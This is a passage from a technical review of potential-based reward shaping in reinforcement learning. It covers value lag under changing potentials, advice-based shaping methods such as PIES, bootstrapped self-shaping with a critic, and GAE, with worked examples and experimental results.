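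Forbes and colleagues also claim that GRM can express every potential-based reward that preserves the optimal policies, but this is true only up to a constant. GRM rewards always sum to zero, whereas the shaping rewards in the chain with Φ(A) = 2 sum to −2. This difference is the same for every policy, so it does not change how the policies rank.

In their main experiment, a PPO agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in an 8 by 8 maze within 640 steps. The bonus for entering a state was α/n, where n counts visits in the current episode. The results below are for α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, the setting with the strongest incentive to stall and collect bonuses. The normalized versions first subtract the average bonus.

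| Reward scheme | Mean episode length after training | Training steps to converge |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 634.8 | never |
| Plain bonus | 62.0 | 6.07 million |
| PBIM | 634.7 | never |
| PBIM, normalized | 51.2 | 1.26 million |
| GRM, delay of 1 step | 35.7 | 5.86 million |
| GRM, delay of 1 step, normalized | 37.5 | 1.67 million |
| GRM, delay of 10 steps | 37.6 | 1.18 million |
| GRM, delay of 10 steps, normalized | 38.0 | 1.19 million |

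The agent with the plain bonus took over 20 steps longer than the best ones because it stalled. PBIM without normalization failed altogether, although the theorem applies to it. Its bonuses are all positive and the whole penalty falls on the last step, so the agent first learns that ending an episode is bad, and reaching the goal ends it. With α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, where stalling earns less reward, all eight schemes solved the maze in 36 to 37 steps on average.

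### Correcting only the bonuses that change a decision

Long episodes break PBIM in practice. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with very rare rewards, an episode can last 4,500 steps. Dividing the first bonus by 0.99^4500 makes it more than 10^19 times larger. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), by the same group, reports penalties of this size, after which the agent stood still and never scored. The paper proposes ADOPS, which corrects a bonus only where the bonus would change which actions look good.

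ADOPS needs separate critics for the task reward (E) and the bonuses (I). It adds to each bonus F a correction F₂, built from

Ω = V_E + V_I − [Q_E + F + γV_I(s')].

The bracket is the value of the action with its bonus, and V_E + V_I is the value of the state under the current policy. If the action is worse than the policy's average, judged by task reward alone (Q_E < V_E), then F₂ = min(0, Ω − ε), where ε is a small positive number. Otherwise F₂ = max(0, Ω).

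Suppose V_E = 5, V_I = 1, Q_E = 4, F = 3 and γV_I(s') = 1. Under the task reward alone, this action is worse than average. With the bonus, its combined value is 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, above the state's 5 + 1 = 6. ADOPS adds a correction of −2 − ε, which puts the action's combined value just below 6. If the bonus were 0.5, the combined value would be 5.5 and ADOPS would make no correction.

With ADOPS, the bonuses no longer have to cancel, so their total can depend on what the agent does. For example, a bonus that doubles the task reward changes no optimal policy, but no potential can express it. ADOPS also drops the condition on future actions and works without episodes. However, its proof assumes exact values. It also assumes that the learner never settles on a policy if changing one action in one state looks no worse before the change and reversing it looks strictly worse afterwards. A real run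 uses the critics' estimates instead of exact values, so its protection is no better than those estimates.

The experiments in *Montezuma's Revenge* used random network distillation (RND), a novelty bonus equal to a network's error in predicting the output of a fixed random network. GRM worked best with a one-step delay but still scored significantly below plain RND (p = 0.031, or 0.009 when normalized). An older method that fades the bonus out by mid-training did well at first but declined as the bonus disappeared. ADOPS scored higher on average than plain RND, but the only variant reported as significantly better (p = 0.038, with 20 runs per method) phased the correction in gradually, because the critics' estimates are poor early in training.

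## Why can learned values mislead even when the shaping terms cancel?

With matched versions of the potential and a final potential of zero, the shaping rewards along a trajectory cancel, leaving only the starting potential. The theorem for changing potentials concerns these sums. But a Q-learning agent compares table entries rather than whole trajectories, and it may have last updated two entries under different versions of the potential. We can use "value lag" to mean the gap between a stored value and the value it should have under the current potential.

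The calculations from here to the maze experiment, worked out here, do not come from a published paper unless the text names one.

### Two actions updated at different times

Suppose an episode starts in state s. Action a ends it with a task reward of 1.0, and action b ends it with 0.9. The terminal potential is zero, so either action earns a shaping reward of −Φ(s). To keep the numbers simple, let each update replace the action's stored value with its target. The agent last tried b when Φ(s) was 0 and a when Φ(s) was 0.5.

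| Action | Φ(s) at last update | Stored value | Correct value if Φ(s) is now 0.5 | Correct value if Φ(s) is now 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| b | 0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The shaping rewards telescoped correctly in both episodes, and a is better by 0.1 under either version, but b looks better by 0.4 in the table.

Once Φ stops changing, further updates correct the error, but the speed depends on Φ's final value. If Φ(s) stays at 0.5, the agent picks b because it looks better, b's value drops to 0.4, and the agent then prefers a. With a more typical learning rate of 0.1, b's value needs 16 updates to fall below 0.5, which takes about 16 visits to s.

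If Φ(s) goes back to 0 and stays there, the agent also picks b, but now each update confirms the value of 0.9. The entry for a stays at 0.5 until the agent tries a at random. If the agent acts at random on 10% of visits, it tries a on 5% of them, so the 16 updates that a needs take about 320 visits. In general, neglected actions look too good after the potential rises, so the agent tries them and corrects the error, but after the potential falls they look too bad, and only exploration can correct them.

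If the potential never settles, the lag can persist. Suppose Φ(s) changes by d between two updates of an entry, always in the same direction. With learning rate α, the lag just before each update approaches d/α. If the agent tries an action less often, Φ(s) drifts more between updates of that action's entry, so the entry lags further behind. For example, suppose the agent starts from the table above with α = 0.1 and tries a on every 20th visit, while Φ(s) falls by 0.001 between visits. The entry for b then lags by about 0.01 and the entry for a by almost 0.2, which is more than the true difference of 0.1 between the actions. The agent continues to prefer b as long as the potential keeps falling at this rate.

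### Errors that spread through bootstrapping

Lag also spreads from one state to another, because Q-learning builds each target from a stored value of the next state. Suppose the table is exactly right for the old potential, so that its entries are Q*(s,a) − Φ_old(s). The potential then changes to Φ_new, and the agent moves from s to s'. Its target is

r + γΦ_new(s') − Φ_new(s) + γ max [Q*(s',a') − Φ_old(s')].

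On average over the possible next states, this equals

Q*(s,a) − Φ_new(s) + E[ γ(Φ_new(s') − Φ_old(s')) ].

The first two terms are the correct shaped value. The last is an error that depends on the action, because the action influences which s' comes next. The agent overestimates actions that lead to states whose potential has risen. By contrast, when the program uses one version of the potential at both ends of a transition, the agent gains by entering states whose potential is about to fall. That gain is part of the return and remains however long the agent trains, whereas the bootstrapping error exists only in the estimates, and further updates remove it once the potential settles.

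This happens in the chain of states A, B and G. With γ = 0.9, Φ(A) = 2 and Φ(B) = 6, the correct shaped values in A are 7.0 for going forward and 6.1 for going back, a move that leaves the agent in A. Φ(A) then rises to 4 and stays there. In each round, the program recomputes every entry from the previous round's table, much as it would with a target network.

| | A forward to B | A back to A |
|---|---|---|
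| Before the change | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| After 1 round | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| After 2 rounds | 5.0 | 4.91 |
| After 3 rounds | 5.0 | 4.1 |

After the first round, going back looks better by 0.9. The target for going back uses the new potential of A in the shaping reward but the old one in the stored value, which adds 0.9 × (4 − 2) = 1.8. The right action is ahead again after two rounds, and the values are exact after three. Longer chains can take many more rounds. Each full round is only guaranteed to multiply the largest error by γ or less, so with γ = 0.99, halving that error may take 69 rounds.

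Raising the potential of every nonterminal state by the same amount can also mislead the agent, because terminal potentials must stay at zero. If the nonterminal potentials rise by 1, the agent temporarily overestimates by γ the value of an action that continues the episode, but not of one that ends it.

Targets that span several steps contain less of this error. If the program adds up n real rewards before it uses a stored value, the shaping terms in between cancel and the error becomes γ^n[Φ_new(s_n) − Φ_old(s_n)], where s_n is the state reached after n steps. A target that runs to the end of the episode contains no stored value, so it has no bootstrapping error, although entries updated at different times can still be inconsistent.

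A closely related term appears in Devlin and Kudenko's proof that no initial Q-table can reproduce a changing potential. They compare a shaped learner with an unshaped one that starts from the original potentials. When both first enter a state s' whose potential has changed since training began at t₀, the shaped learner's value for the action just taken shifts by an extra αγ[Φ(s',t') − Φ(s',t₀)]. The values of the other actions do not shift, so the order of the actions may change. They argue that, for a single agent, any such change is temporary and affects only exploration.

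### Removing the lag also removes the guidance

A program can eliminate this lag in a table. Whenever the potential of a state changes, it subtracts the change from all Q-values of that state:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) − [Φ_new(s) − Φ_old(s)] for every action a.

In the chain, Φ(A) rises by 2, so the two entries for A immediately drop from 7.0 and 6.1 to their correct new values, 5.0 and 4.1. Subtracting 2 from both entries doesn't change the order of the actions.

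But it also cancels everything that the new potential could have contributed. Let U(s,a) = Q(s,a) + Φ_k(s), where Φ_k is the current version, and suppose that versions change only between episodes. A change of version leaves U as it was, because Q falls by exactly as much as Φ rises. A learning update moves Q(s,a) by

α[ r + γΦ_k(s') − Φ_k(s) + γ max Q(s',a') − Q(s,a) ].

Substituting U − Φ_k for Q makes all the potentials cancel:

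α[ r + γ max U(s',a') − U(s,a) ].

This is ordinary Q-learning without shaping, starting from the table Q₀ + Φ₀. U and Q rank the actions in a state identically, so the agent behaves exactly like an unshaped learner that starts from that table. Later versions of the potential therefore don't affect its behavior. This extends Wiewiora's equivalence for fixed potentials to potentials that change during training.

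When values are stored in a table, then, later versions of a potential affect learning only through lag. If a program concludes halfway through training that a room leads to the exit and raises the room's potential, the bootstrapping error makes actions leading into the room look better for a while. The agent goes there more often and may find the exit sooner. If the program is wrong about the room, the same error draws the agent to the wrong place. By contrast, the disagreement between a and b in the first example arises only because the agent last tried them at different times, so it contains no information about the task.

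Neural networks have no separate entries to correct, and their lag also depends on how fast the weights change. Keddouri and colleagues partly blame this kind of lag for the failures in their system, in which a language model can issue new potential weights after every episode. They argue that even without a replay buffer, the rewards would change faster than the value function could adapt.

### Random potentials in a maze

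Devlin and Kudenko tested whether tabular Q-learning can still learn when the potentials never settle. The shortest route through their maze takes 41 steps. The agent received −1 per step and +100 at the goal, and the program reset any episode that reached 1,000 steps. Each time the agent entered a state, the program drew a new potential for that state. One group of agents had potentials drawn uniformly between 0 and 50. Another had potentials between 0 and the state's distance from the goal, which tends to reward moving away from the goal.

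The learning rate was 0.05 and γ was 1. Exploration fell steadily from 40% of actions to none over the first 500 of 1,000 episodes. Averaged over 100 runs, both shaped groups learned more slowly than the unshaped agents, but all three learned the 41-step route. Devlin and Kudenko presented this as the first published example of an agent converging even though its shaping rewards were known not to converge.

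These potentials were noisy but did not drift. In the first group the mean was 25 everywhere. In the second it was half the distance to the goal, so a step towards the goal drew a shaping penalty of about 0.5 on average. The agents therefore faced ordinary shaping with a fixed potential, plus noise. Repeated updates average out much of that noise, but they would not average out a steady trend. At a learning rate of 0.05, an entry trails a steadily moving potential by about 20 times the change between updates. The maze results are therefore weak evidence about a critic whose estimates rise for most of training.

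Their other experiment shows that temporary errors can have lasting effects when several agents learn at once. In this coordination game, the first agent chooses between a safe branch worth 5 and a branch where both agents earn 10 if they pick the same action and lose 10 if they don't. The learning rate was 0.5, so a single random potential could change a stored value a lot. Some agents had potentials between 0 and 50 in every state. Others had potentials of 35 to 50 in the state with a reward of -10 and at most 15 elsewhere, so shaping rewarded the worst outcome.

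Devlin and Kudenko attribute the shaped agents' greater success in this game to changes in how they explored. The agents did not settle on the worst outcome even when the shaping favored it. Further learning undoes the effects of lag for a single agent, but when two agents learn together, each adapts to the other's behavior, so a temporary error can decide which equilibrium they reach.

### Turning arbitrary advice into a potential

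A method for using advice shows how hard it is to correct for a moving potential. People often find it easier to recommend actions than to assign numbers to states. A potential can include actions, but the obvious way to write a recommendation can penalize the recommended action. If Φ(s,a) is 1 for a recommended action and 0 everywhere else, then, without discounting, the shaping reward for taking that action is 0 − 1 = −1.

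Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, proposed to learn the potential instead. Their method, dynamic potential-based advice, starts from any advice reward, such as +1 for each recommended action. A second value function Φ(s,a) learns from the negative of this reward while the agent trains, and its successive estimates supply the potential:

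F = γΦ_{t+1}(s',a') − Φ_t(s,a).

Once Φ has converged, it satisfies Φ(s,a) = −advice(s,a) + γE[Φ(s',a')]. Rearranging this shows that F equals the advice on average, so the method expresses the adviser's intended reward as a difference of potentials.

In a 20 by 20 grid, with advice to go right or down towards the goal, an agent using the method learned faster than one without advice. An agent that received the same advice as a plain bonus found a cycle of rewarded moves and got worse with training. In a second test, agents had to balance a pole on a cart for up to 10,000 steps. In the last tenth of training, the method averaged 9,982 steps, compared with 5,115 without advice, 9,511 with a plain bonus and 9,860 with a fixed potential based on the pole's angle. Each method used its best discount factor.

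Harutyunyan and colleagues also claimed that the method preserves the optimal policy if Φ starts at zero. The claim fails because the telescoping sum leaves −Φ_t(s,a), not −Φ₀(s,a). Their own result about the average of F shows that the error is serious. Φ is the value of the negated advice, so after convergence −Φ_t(s,a) is the total advice reward the agent can expect after taking a. The agent therefore maximizes task reward plus advice, just as it would with the plain bonus the method was meant to replace.

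The original experiments did not reveal this because they used only helpful advice. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian et al., 2020) tested harmful advice in a 2-by-2 grid. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, while the advice added 1 for each move away from the goal. An agent next to the goal therefore gained more by stepping away than by finishing, because it earned 1 immediately and could still reach the goal later. Over 50 runs with γ = 0.3, the original method failed to converge to the optimal policy, and starting with more exploration did not help.

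Behboudian and colleagues corrected the method by having the agent choose the action with the highest Q(s,a) + Φ_t(s,a), where Q is the shaped value and Φ_t is the current potential. The corrected agent found the optimal policy despite the harmful advice, but with helpful advice it learned more slowly than an agent with no advice.

They traced the slowdown to Q lagging behind Φ. Because Φ learns from negated advice, helpful advice makes it increasingly negative for the recommended actions. Suppose Φ(s,a) was −0.4 when the agent last updated Q(s,a) and is now −0.6. The stored value includes +0.4 from the older potential, and the correction adds −0.6. The recommended action ends up 0.2 below its unshaped value, so the agent is less likely to choose it. If Q had kept up with Φ, the two terms would have cancelled and the advice would have had no effect, as in the compensation argument above.

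Bahrpeyma cites the episode as evidence that an incorrect claim of invariance can go unnoticed while later researchers adopt the method. Faster learning in experiments does not show that a guarantee holds, particularly if every experiment uses good advice.

### Keeping advice out of the reward

Behboudian and colleagues' replacement, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), avoids the problem by leaving the reward alone. One table, Q, learns only from the task reward. The other, Φ, again learns from the negated advice. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

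Q(s,a) − ξΦ(s,a).

Subtracting Φ favors the recommended actions. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. The agent then learns as an ordinary learner would and converges to the optimal policy under the usual conditions. Because Q never contains any advice, it needs no correction that could disagree with an old potential.

PIES found the optimal policy in the small grid under harmful advice. Under helpful advice, it learned slightly faster than an agent without advice, though the task was already easy. In the 20 by 20 grid and a version of the pole-balancing task, it learned clearly faster than both the unshaped agent and the corrected method. Its invariance is weaker than the kind potentials provide, because it applies only after the advice has gone. While ξ is above zero, bad advice can still determine what the agent does.

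The speed at which ξ falls also matters, and Behboudian and colleagues tuned it to the quality of the advice. In the small grid, they used C = 5 for harmful advice and C = 50 for helpful advice. A designer who does not know whether the advice is good cannot make that choice before training. Satsangi and Behboudian (2023) therefore use an algorithm that chooses before each episode whether to follow the advice or the agent's own Q-values, and learns from the returns which works better. They describe it in *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning*.

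Past returns can mislead an agent making this choice for much the same reason that old Q-values do. The agent's policy improves with practice, so its average return so far understates what it can achieve later. In a 20 by 20 grid with a goal worth 100, Satsangi and Behboudian gave advice that led to an easier goal worth 5. A simple rule that usually picked the option with the better average kept following the advice. Two of their methods instead estimate how much each option could still improve, assuming that returns do not fall with practice, and both recovered the route to the larger reward. With advice from a trained agent, their methods also learned pole balancing faster than an agent without advice. They tried only one of the methods in the video game Pong, where it also learned faster with such advice than an agent without it.

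Fading out the guidance hurts performance when the agent still needs it. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* applied a modified PIES to a novelty bonus in *Montezuma's Revenge*, and the agent's performance declined halfway through training and never recovered. The paper attributes the good early results mainly to the smaller bonus, since the full-sized one was probably too large. Unlike the original PIES, which fades a bias on the choice of actions, this version faded a bonus within the reward.

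## What happens when the agent's own critic is the potential?

A critic estimates the quantity that would make the best potential of all, the optimal value V*(s) = max Q*(s,a). In the chain of states A, B and G, V* is 9 in A and 10 in B, and the potential of G stays at 0. With V* as the potential and γ = 0.9, the rewards become:

| Move | Task reward | Shaping reward F | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forward to B | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 | 0 |
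| A back to A | 0 | 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9 | −0.9 |
| B forward to G | 10 | 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |
| B back to A | 0 | 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −1.9 | −1.9 |

The best move in each state earns 0, and the other move immediately earns a negative reward equal in size to the action gap, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would act optimally. The shaped optimal values are zero everywhere, which Klassen notes would make learning easy. Course slides from Brown University (2024) add that value iteration, which recomputes all values in rounds, then needs only one round if it starts from zero.

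But an agent that knew V* would have nothing left to learn, so in practice the potential is the critic's current estimate of V*. The critic then learns from rewards that its own estimates have altered, which creates a feedback loop.

An older method, Grześ and Kudenko's SARSA-RS, avoids most of this loop by keeping two value functions. *Reward Shaping with Dynamic Trajectory Aggregation* (Okudo and Yamada, 2021) describes how it works. A designer sorts the states into groups, and a coarse value function over the groups learns from the task reward alone. This function is the potential used to train the agent's detailed value function. Information about a distant reward spreads faster through the groups because there are far fewer of them than states.

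Okudo and Yamada replaced the hand-made groups with subgoals chosen by people, so two subgoals divide an episode into three stages. They report faster learning than without shaping in two navigation tasks and a robot-arm task, and they rely on Devlin and Kudenko's theorem for policy invariance. But their pseudocode updates a stage's value just before computing the shaping reward for leaving it, so the value subtracted is newer than the value added on arrival. Elsewhere they write that updated values apply only from the next episode, in which case both values would come from the same version.

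### Closing the loop

Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, use a single critic for both jobs. Their potential is

Φ(s) = η max Q(s,a),

where the maximum is over actions and η is a constant that sets the strength of the shaping. Writing V(s) for max Q(s,a), the learning target for a transition from s to s' becomes

r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γV(s') = r + γ(1 + η)V(s') − ηV(s).

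This takes a one-line change to existing Q-learning code. The changed line runs on sampled transitions just before the program computes the targets, so replay never uses a stale shaping reward.

Under this formula, if the critic overestimates V(s') by 1, the targets for actions leading to s' rise by γ(1 + η) instead of γ. With η = 2, the error spreads backwards three times as strongly. The overestimate also lowers the targets for actions taken in s' by η, which pushes the estimate back down.

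These two effects balance at a definite point. Taking the best action on both sides and moving ηV(s) to the left gives

(1 + η)V(s) = max E[ r + γ(1 + η)V(s') ].

This is the original Bellman equation with (1 + η)V in place of V*. If the critic's values converge, they therefore converge to V*/(1 + η), and the potential converges to ηV*/(1 + η). The printed theorem omits the η in the numerator of the potential's limit, but the proof ends with the correct expression.

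With η = 1, the agent's potential ends up at half of V*, because the critic learns shaped values, which shrink as the potential grows. With η = 2 the potential reaches two-thirds of V*, and with η = 10 about 91%. In the chain with η = 2, the potentials converge to 6 in A and 6.67 in B. The shaped values in A are 3 for going forward and 2.1 for going back, so the action gap is still 0.9.

The agent's final policy is therefore optimal if the critic converges. Unlike the telescoping argument, this claim is about the policy that learning converges to. Adamczyk and colleagues also note that their potential changes with training updates, whereas the potential in Devlin and Kudenko's theorem changes with environment steps.

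Other work that uses a learned value as the potential makes weaker claims. *Length Value Model* (2026) considers shaping a language model's training with a learned model of output length. It claims invariance if the length model stays fixed while the policy trains, and warns that the standard guarantee "no longer applies directly" if both change together.

### The proof and its range

Adamczyk and colleagues prove convergence by showing that each full round of updates brings any two value tables closer together. Suppose the largest difference between two tables is D. The term −ηV(s) can contribute at most |η|D to the difference between the new tables, and the term γ(1 + η)V(s') at most γ(1 + η)D. The tables must therefore approach each other if

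|η| + γ(1 + η) < 1.

This always holds for η between −1 and 0. For positive η, it holds only if η < (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). That limit is about 0.11 when γ is 0.8, but only about 0.005 when γ is 0.99. The Atari experiments used a γ of 0.99 and positive values of η that ranged from 0.5 to 10, about 100 to 2,000 times the limit.

For any η above −1, V*/(1 + η) is the equation's only solution, even when η exceeds the limit, but the proof then no longer shows that the updates converge to it. In a 7 by 7 grid with γ = 0.8, the updates still converged with η at about three times the limit, and they needed roughly 20% fewer rounds than without shaping. The project's code page, *ShapedRL*, lists better bounds as future work.

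Adamczyk and colleagues prove that no fixed potential produces the same updates as this method, so the method is not equivalent to the Q-value initialization Wiewiora described. The mismatch comes from the change in V between rounds, a form of the value lag described in the previous section.

### Why much larger values can work

The analysis below, derived for this report, assumes that the critic is a table of values and the policy is fixed. It suggests that the limit on η depends mainly on how far each update moves the critic.

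With learning rate α, an update changes V(s) by

α[ r + γ(1 + η)V(s') − (1 + η)V(s) ] = α(1 + η)[ r/(1 + η) + γV(s') − V(s) ].

The right-hand side is an ordinary update without shaping, with a learning rate of α(1 + η) and rewards divided by 1 + η. Adamczyk and colleagues state this equivalence as a proposition. When averaged over the possible next states, these updates converge if α(1 + η) is below 2/(1 + γ). Setting α = 1 gives the limit in their theorem, so the theorem describes a learner that fully replaces each value in every round. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, η can be as large as 9. The updates converge for any η above −1 if the learning rate is small enough.

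Even with full updates, the limit applies to a worst case, in which the policy alternates between two states. On a route that leads to a goal and never revisits a state, full updates converge for any η between −1 and 1, which is consistent with the grid result.

In deep Q-learning, the target network supplies the value of the next state and stays frozen between copies, but the potential can come from either network. If it comes from the target network, the online network trains for a long time towards targets that contain an old −ηV(s). Suppose an agent in B always steps forward, earns 10 and ends the episode. If the online network fits its target fully between copies, each copy changes the value of B from V to 10 − ηV. If the potential comes from the online network instead, the subtracted term changes along with the estimate, and small steps lead to the value that satisfies V = 10 − ηV.

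| Value of B after | Target-network potential, η = 0.5 | Target-network potential, η = 2 | Online potential, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 copy | 10 | 10 | 3.33 |
| 2 copies | 5 | −10 | 3.33 |
| 3 copies | 7.5 | 30 | 3.33 |
| 4 copies | 6.25 | −50 | 3.33 |
| Correct value | 6.67 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

With the target network as the potential and η above 1, the correction for an overestimate arrives late and is larger than the error, so the values swing more and more widely. With the online network as the potential, the swings don't grow for any positive η. If the largest error in the target network is e, the largest error when the online network is next copied to it is at most γe/(1 + η − γη), which is smaller than e.

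This may explain why Adamczyk and colleagues found that the online network worked far better as the potential than the target network. They had expected the slower target network to provide a steadier potential, but in their settings they needed the online network to get any benefit from shaping.

In practice, the online network rarely fits the target fully between copies. If it closes a share f of the gap, the error in B grows once f exceeds 2/(1 + η), which is two-thirds for η = 2 and 18% for η = 10. The Atari runs made about 250 gradient updates between copies, but how much of the gap they closed is unknown.

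Another possible explanation is that the online network is more up to date. In runs of deep Q-learning on four simplified Atari games, *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the online network was closer to the next target network than the current target network was in 97.8% of snapshots, and about a third closer on average. Comparing the two potentials at η = 0.5 would help separate these explanations. According to the table, neither should diverge there, so if the online network still had a large advantage, something other than divergence would have to be causing it.

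Bahrpeyma recommends the opposite choice, computing the potential from a target network and updating it less often than the critic, but describes this as a design suggestion rather than an established solution. *SLOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does use a target network for its potential. Its agents plan by simulating many action sequences with a learned model and keeping the best. When rewards are rare, nearly all simulated sequences score zero, so the planner averages random actions. Li and colleagues therefore train the model to predict shaped rewards, with η times the target network's highest Q-value as the potential. Since rare successes barely raise an average, they also train the critic to weight its estimates towards the upper end of observed returns. They tested the method on more than 30 tasks and on real robots, and report that it consistently outperformed leading alternatives.

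Their target network is a moving average that shifts slightly at each update, instead of a copy replaced after many steps. In the linear analysis, if the critic keeps up with its targets and the average moves by a small fraction at each update, the average follows the stable small-step rule above. A target-network potential can therefore be stable with gradual updates even if it is unstable with occasional copies. Li and colleagues claim policy invariance only for each snapshot of the potential, held fixed while the agent plans and trains.

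### What the potential adds to learning

A critic contains no knowledge from outside the agent, so it is not obvious why using it twice should help. For a critic that estimates only state values, the equivalence above gives a plain answer: the agent learns as it would with smaller rewards and a higher learning rate. Q-learning behaves differently, because an extra term remains in its update. For an action a in state s, the change in Q(s,a) is

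α(1 + η)[ r/(1 + η) + γV(s') − Q(s,a) + (η/(1 + η))(Q(s,a) − V(s)) ].

Adamczyk and colleagues call the last term a regularization of the advantage, the difference Q(s,a) − V(s). The term enlarges the advantage, whereas regularization usually shrinks a quantity. It is negative for any action that looks worse than the best one, so it lowers that action's value further. Dividing the rewards by 1 + η would otherwise divide the gaps between actions too, but this term keeps them at full size. In the chain with η = 2, the value of A falls from 9 to 3 while the gap between its two actions stays at 0.9. Such a gap may be easier for a neural network to represent when the values around it are smaller, though Adamczyk and colleagues did not test this explanation.

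Negative values of η reverse the effect. With η = −0.5, the theorem guarantees convergence, but the potential converges to −V*, so the shaping reward is larger when the next state has a lower value. In the chain, stepping from A to B earns a shaping reward of 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, while going back to A earns 9 − 0.9 × 9 = 0.9. In all the experiments with neural networks, negative values did worse than no shaping, and in Atari they did worse even than η = 10.

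### Results in Atari and continuous control

The main experiment used 40 Atari games and DQN, the original deep Q-learning algorithm. Adamczyk and colleagues trained each agent for 10 million steps, with five random seeds for every game and every η in {0, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10}. For each game, they compared the unshaped agent (η = 0) with the agent trained at the best non-zero η.

By this measure, shaping improved the score by more than 10% in 21 games, and by more than 100% in 5 of those. It did harm in 6 games. The median score over all games rose from 45% to 60% of the human level. Shaping sped up learning most clearly in the first 1.5 million steps or so, and some of the advantage lasted to the end.

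Choosing the best of six settings after the fact favors the shaped agent. If shaping had no effect in any game, the unshaped agent would have the highest of the seven averages in only about one game in seven, or 5.7 games out of 40. Six harmed games is about what chance would produce, so it does not show that shaping is usually harmless. The gains of more than 100% are harder to attribute to selection, although five seeds leave a lot of noise. Using one η for every game is a better test. The best value was then about 2, and higher values gave worse results.

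Bahrpeyma proposes that studies of changing rewards give every method a comparable tuning budget, since a gain may otherwise reflect a wider search. Here the unshaped agent had one setting and the shaped agent had six, all with a learning rate of 0.0001. Because self-shaping acts partly like a higher learning rate, an unshaped agent trained at 0.0003 would be a useful comparison for η = 2. The experiment took about 1,600 GPU-days, so each added setting takes a lot of compute.

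For tasks with continuous actions, such as setting the force on a joint, Adamczyk and colleagues used TD3, which trains a policy network to choose actions and other networks to estimate their value. Finding the best of infinitely many actions at every step is impractical, so the program uses the value of the action the policy network chooses. In a pendulum swing-up task, averaged over 20 runs, shaping improved on plain TD3 across a wide range of η. With a simulated hopping robot the gain was small enough to be noise, and with a simulated humanoid there was no significant gain.

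### Masking the critic where an episode ends

Standard Q-learning code already multiplies the next state's value by zero when the episode ends. To keep terminal potentials at zero, the programmer has to apply the same mask to Φ(s') in the shaping reward. Without the mask, the shaping reward includes the network's output for a terminal state. No learning target corrects that output, because the agent never acts from that state, so it depends on how the network generalizes from similar states.

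Suppose the chain also has a pit next to A, where the episode ends with no reward. With η = 2 and γ = 0.9, going forward from A has a shaped value of 3, and A's potential is 6. With the mask, falling into the pit is worth 0 − 6 = −6, which is 9 less than going forward, as in the original task. Without the mask, if the network's output for the pit is the same as for A, falling in is worth 0.9 × 2 × 3 − 6 = −0.6, which is only 3.6 less than going forward. If that output is above 5, falling in looks like the best action.

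In the Atari experiments, losing a life ended the episode for learning purposes, even though the game continued, so the mask must apply at every lost life, not just at the end of the game.

### Advantages as shaping rewards

Many agents already use a critic as a potential under another name. Actor-critic algorithms such as PPO raise the probability of actions with a positive advantage, meaning actions that turn out better than the policy's average. The simplest estimate of an action's advantage is

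δ = r + γV(s') − V(s).

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that the TD error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), is the task reward plus a shaping reward with Φ = V. V estimates the value of the current policy, not the optimal value. If V is exact, δ equals the advantage on average, and the shaped value of the current policy is zero in every state.

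Their method, generalized advantage estimation (GAE), adds up these shaped rewards with a steeper discount:

δ₀ + γλδ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …, with λ between 0 and 1.

At λ = 1 the potentials telescope, leaving the discounted task rewards minus V(s₀). The estimate is then unbiased whatever the critic's errors, but noisy, because it includes the luck of the whole trajectory. At λ = 0 it consists of the first shaped reward alone, which is much less noisy but relies entirely on the critic. In between, each later state on the trajectory leaves a term

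γ(1 − λ)(γλ)^(l−1) V(s_l),

where l counts steps from the start. The leftover is deliberate. It stands in for the later rewards that the steeper discount cuts off, and it does so correctly only if V is right.

Suppose the critic in the chain correctly gives V(A) = 9 for an agent that always goes forward, but wrongly gives V(B) = 5 instead of 10. One trajectory goes straight to G, and the other wastes its first step by going back to A.

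| λ | Estimated advantage of going forward from A | Estimated advantage of going back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.5 | −0.9 |
| 0.95 | −0.23 | −1.09 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.9 |

At λ = 0 the agent would learn to go back. At λ = 0.95 the estimates are slightly off, but going forward looks better than going back. Schulman and colleagues warn that bias can be worse than noise, because it can lead an algorithm to a poor policy even with unlimited data.

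Both methods use V as a potential, but GAE has no loop like the one in Bootstrapped Reward Shaping. Its critic learns from the task rewards, so its values do not shrink by a factor of 1 + η. PPO implementations normally compute all the advantages in a batch before they update the critic, so each batch uses one version of the potential.

The identity also limits what explicit shaping can do for such an agent. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that if the critic has fully adapted to the shaped task, so that it outputs V − Φ, the added potentials cancel within each δ:

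r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ[V(s') − Φ(s')] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = r + γV(s') − V(s).

When the critic equals V − Φ, every advantage estimate is the same as without shaping, for any λ. This requires zero potential at terminal states, correct bootstrapping at time limits and unnormalized rewards. Under those conditions, an added potential Φ can guide a PPO agent only while its critic differs from V − Φ. In the mazes, the critic could not match V − Φ exactly because Φ depended on the agent's position in the whole maze and the critic saw only nearby cells.

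## How does running normalization of observations move the potential?

A potential can drift even when its weights never change. Many programs rescale each observation before a network reads it, and keep adjusting the scale as data comes in. With running normalization, the network receives

x̂ = (x − μ_n)/σ_n

instead of the raw measurement x. Here μ_n and σ_n are the mean and standard deviation of that measurement after n observations. If a network f computes the potential from the normalized input, then Φ_n(x) = f((x − μ_n)/σ_n). Any change in μ_n or σ_n therefore creates a new version of the potential, even with f frozen.

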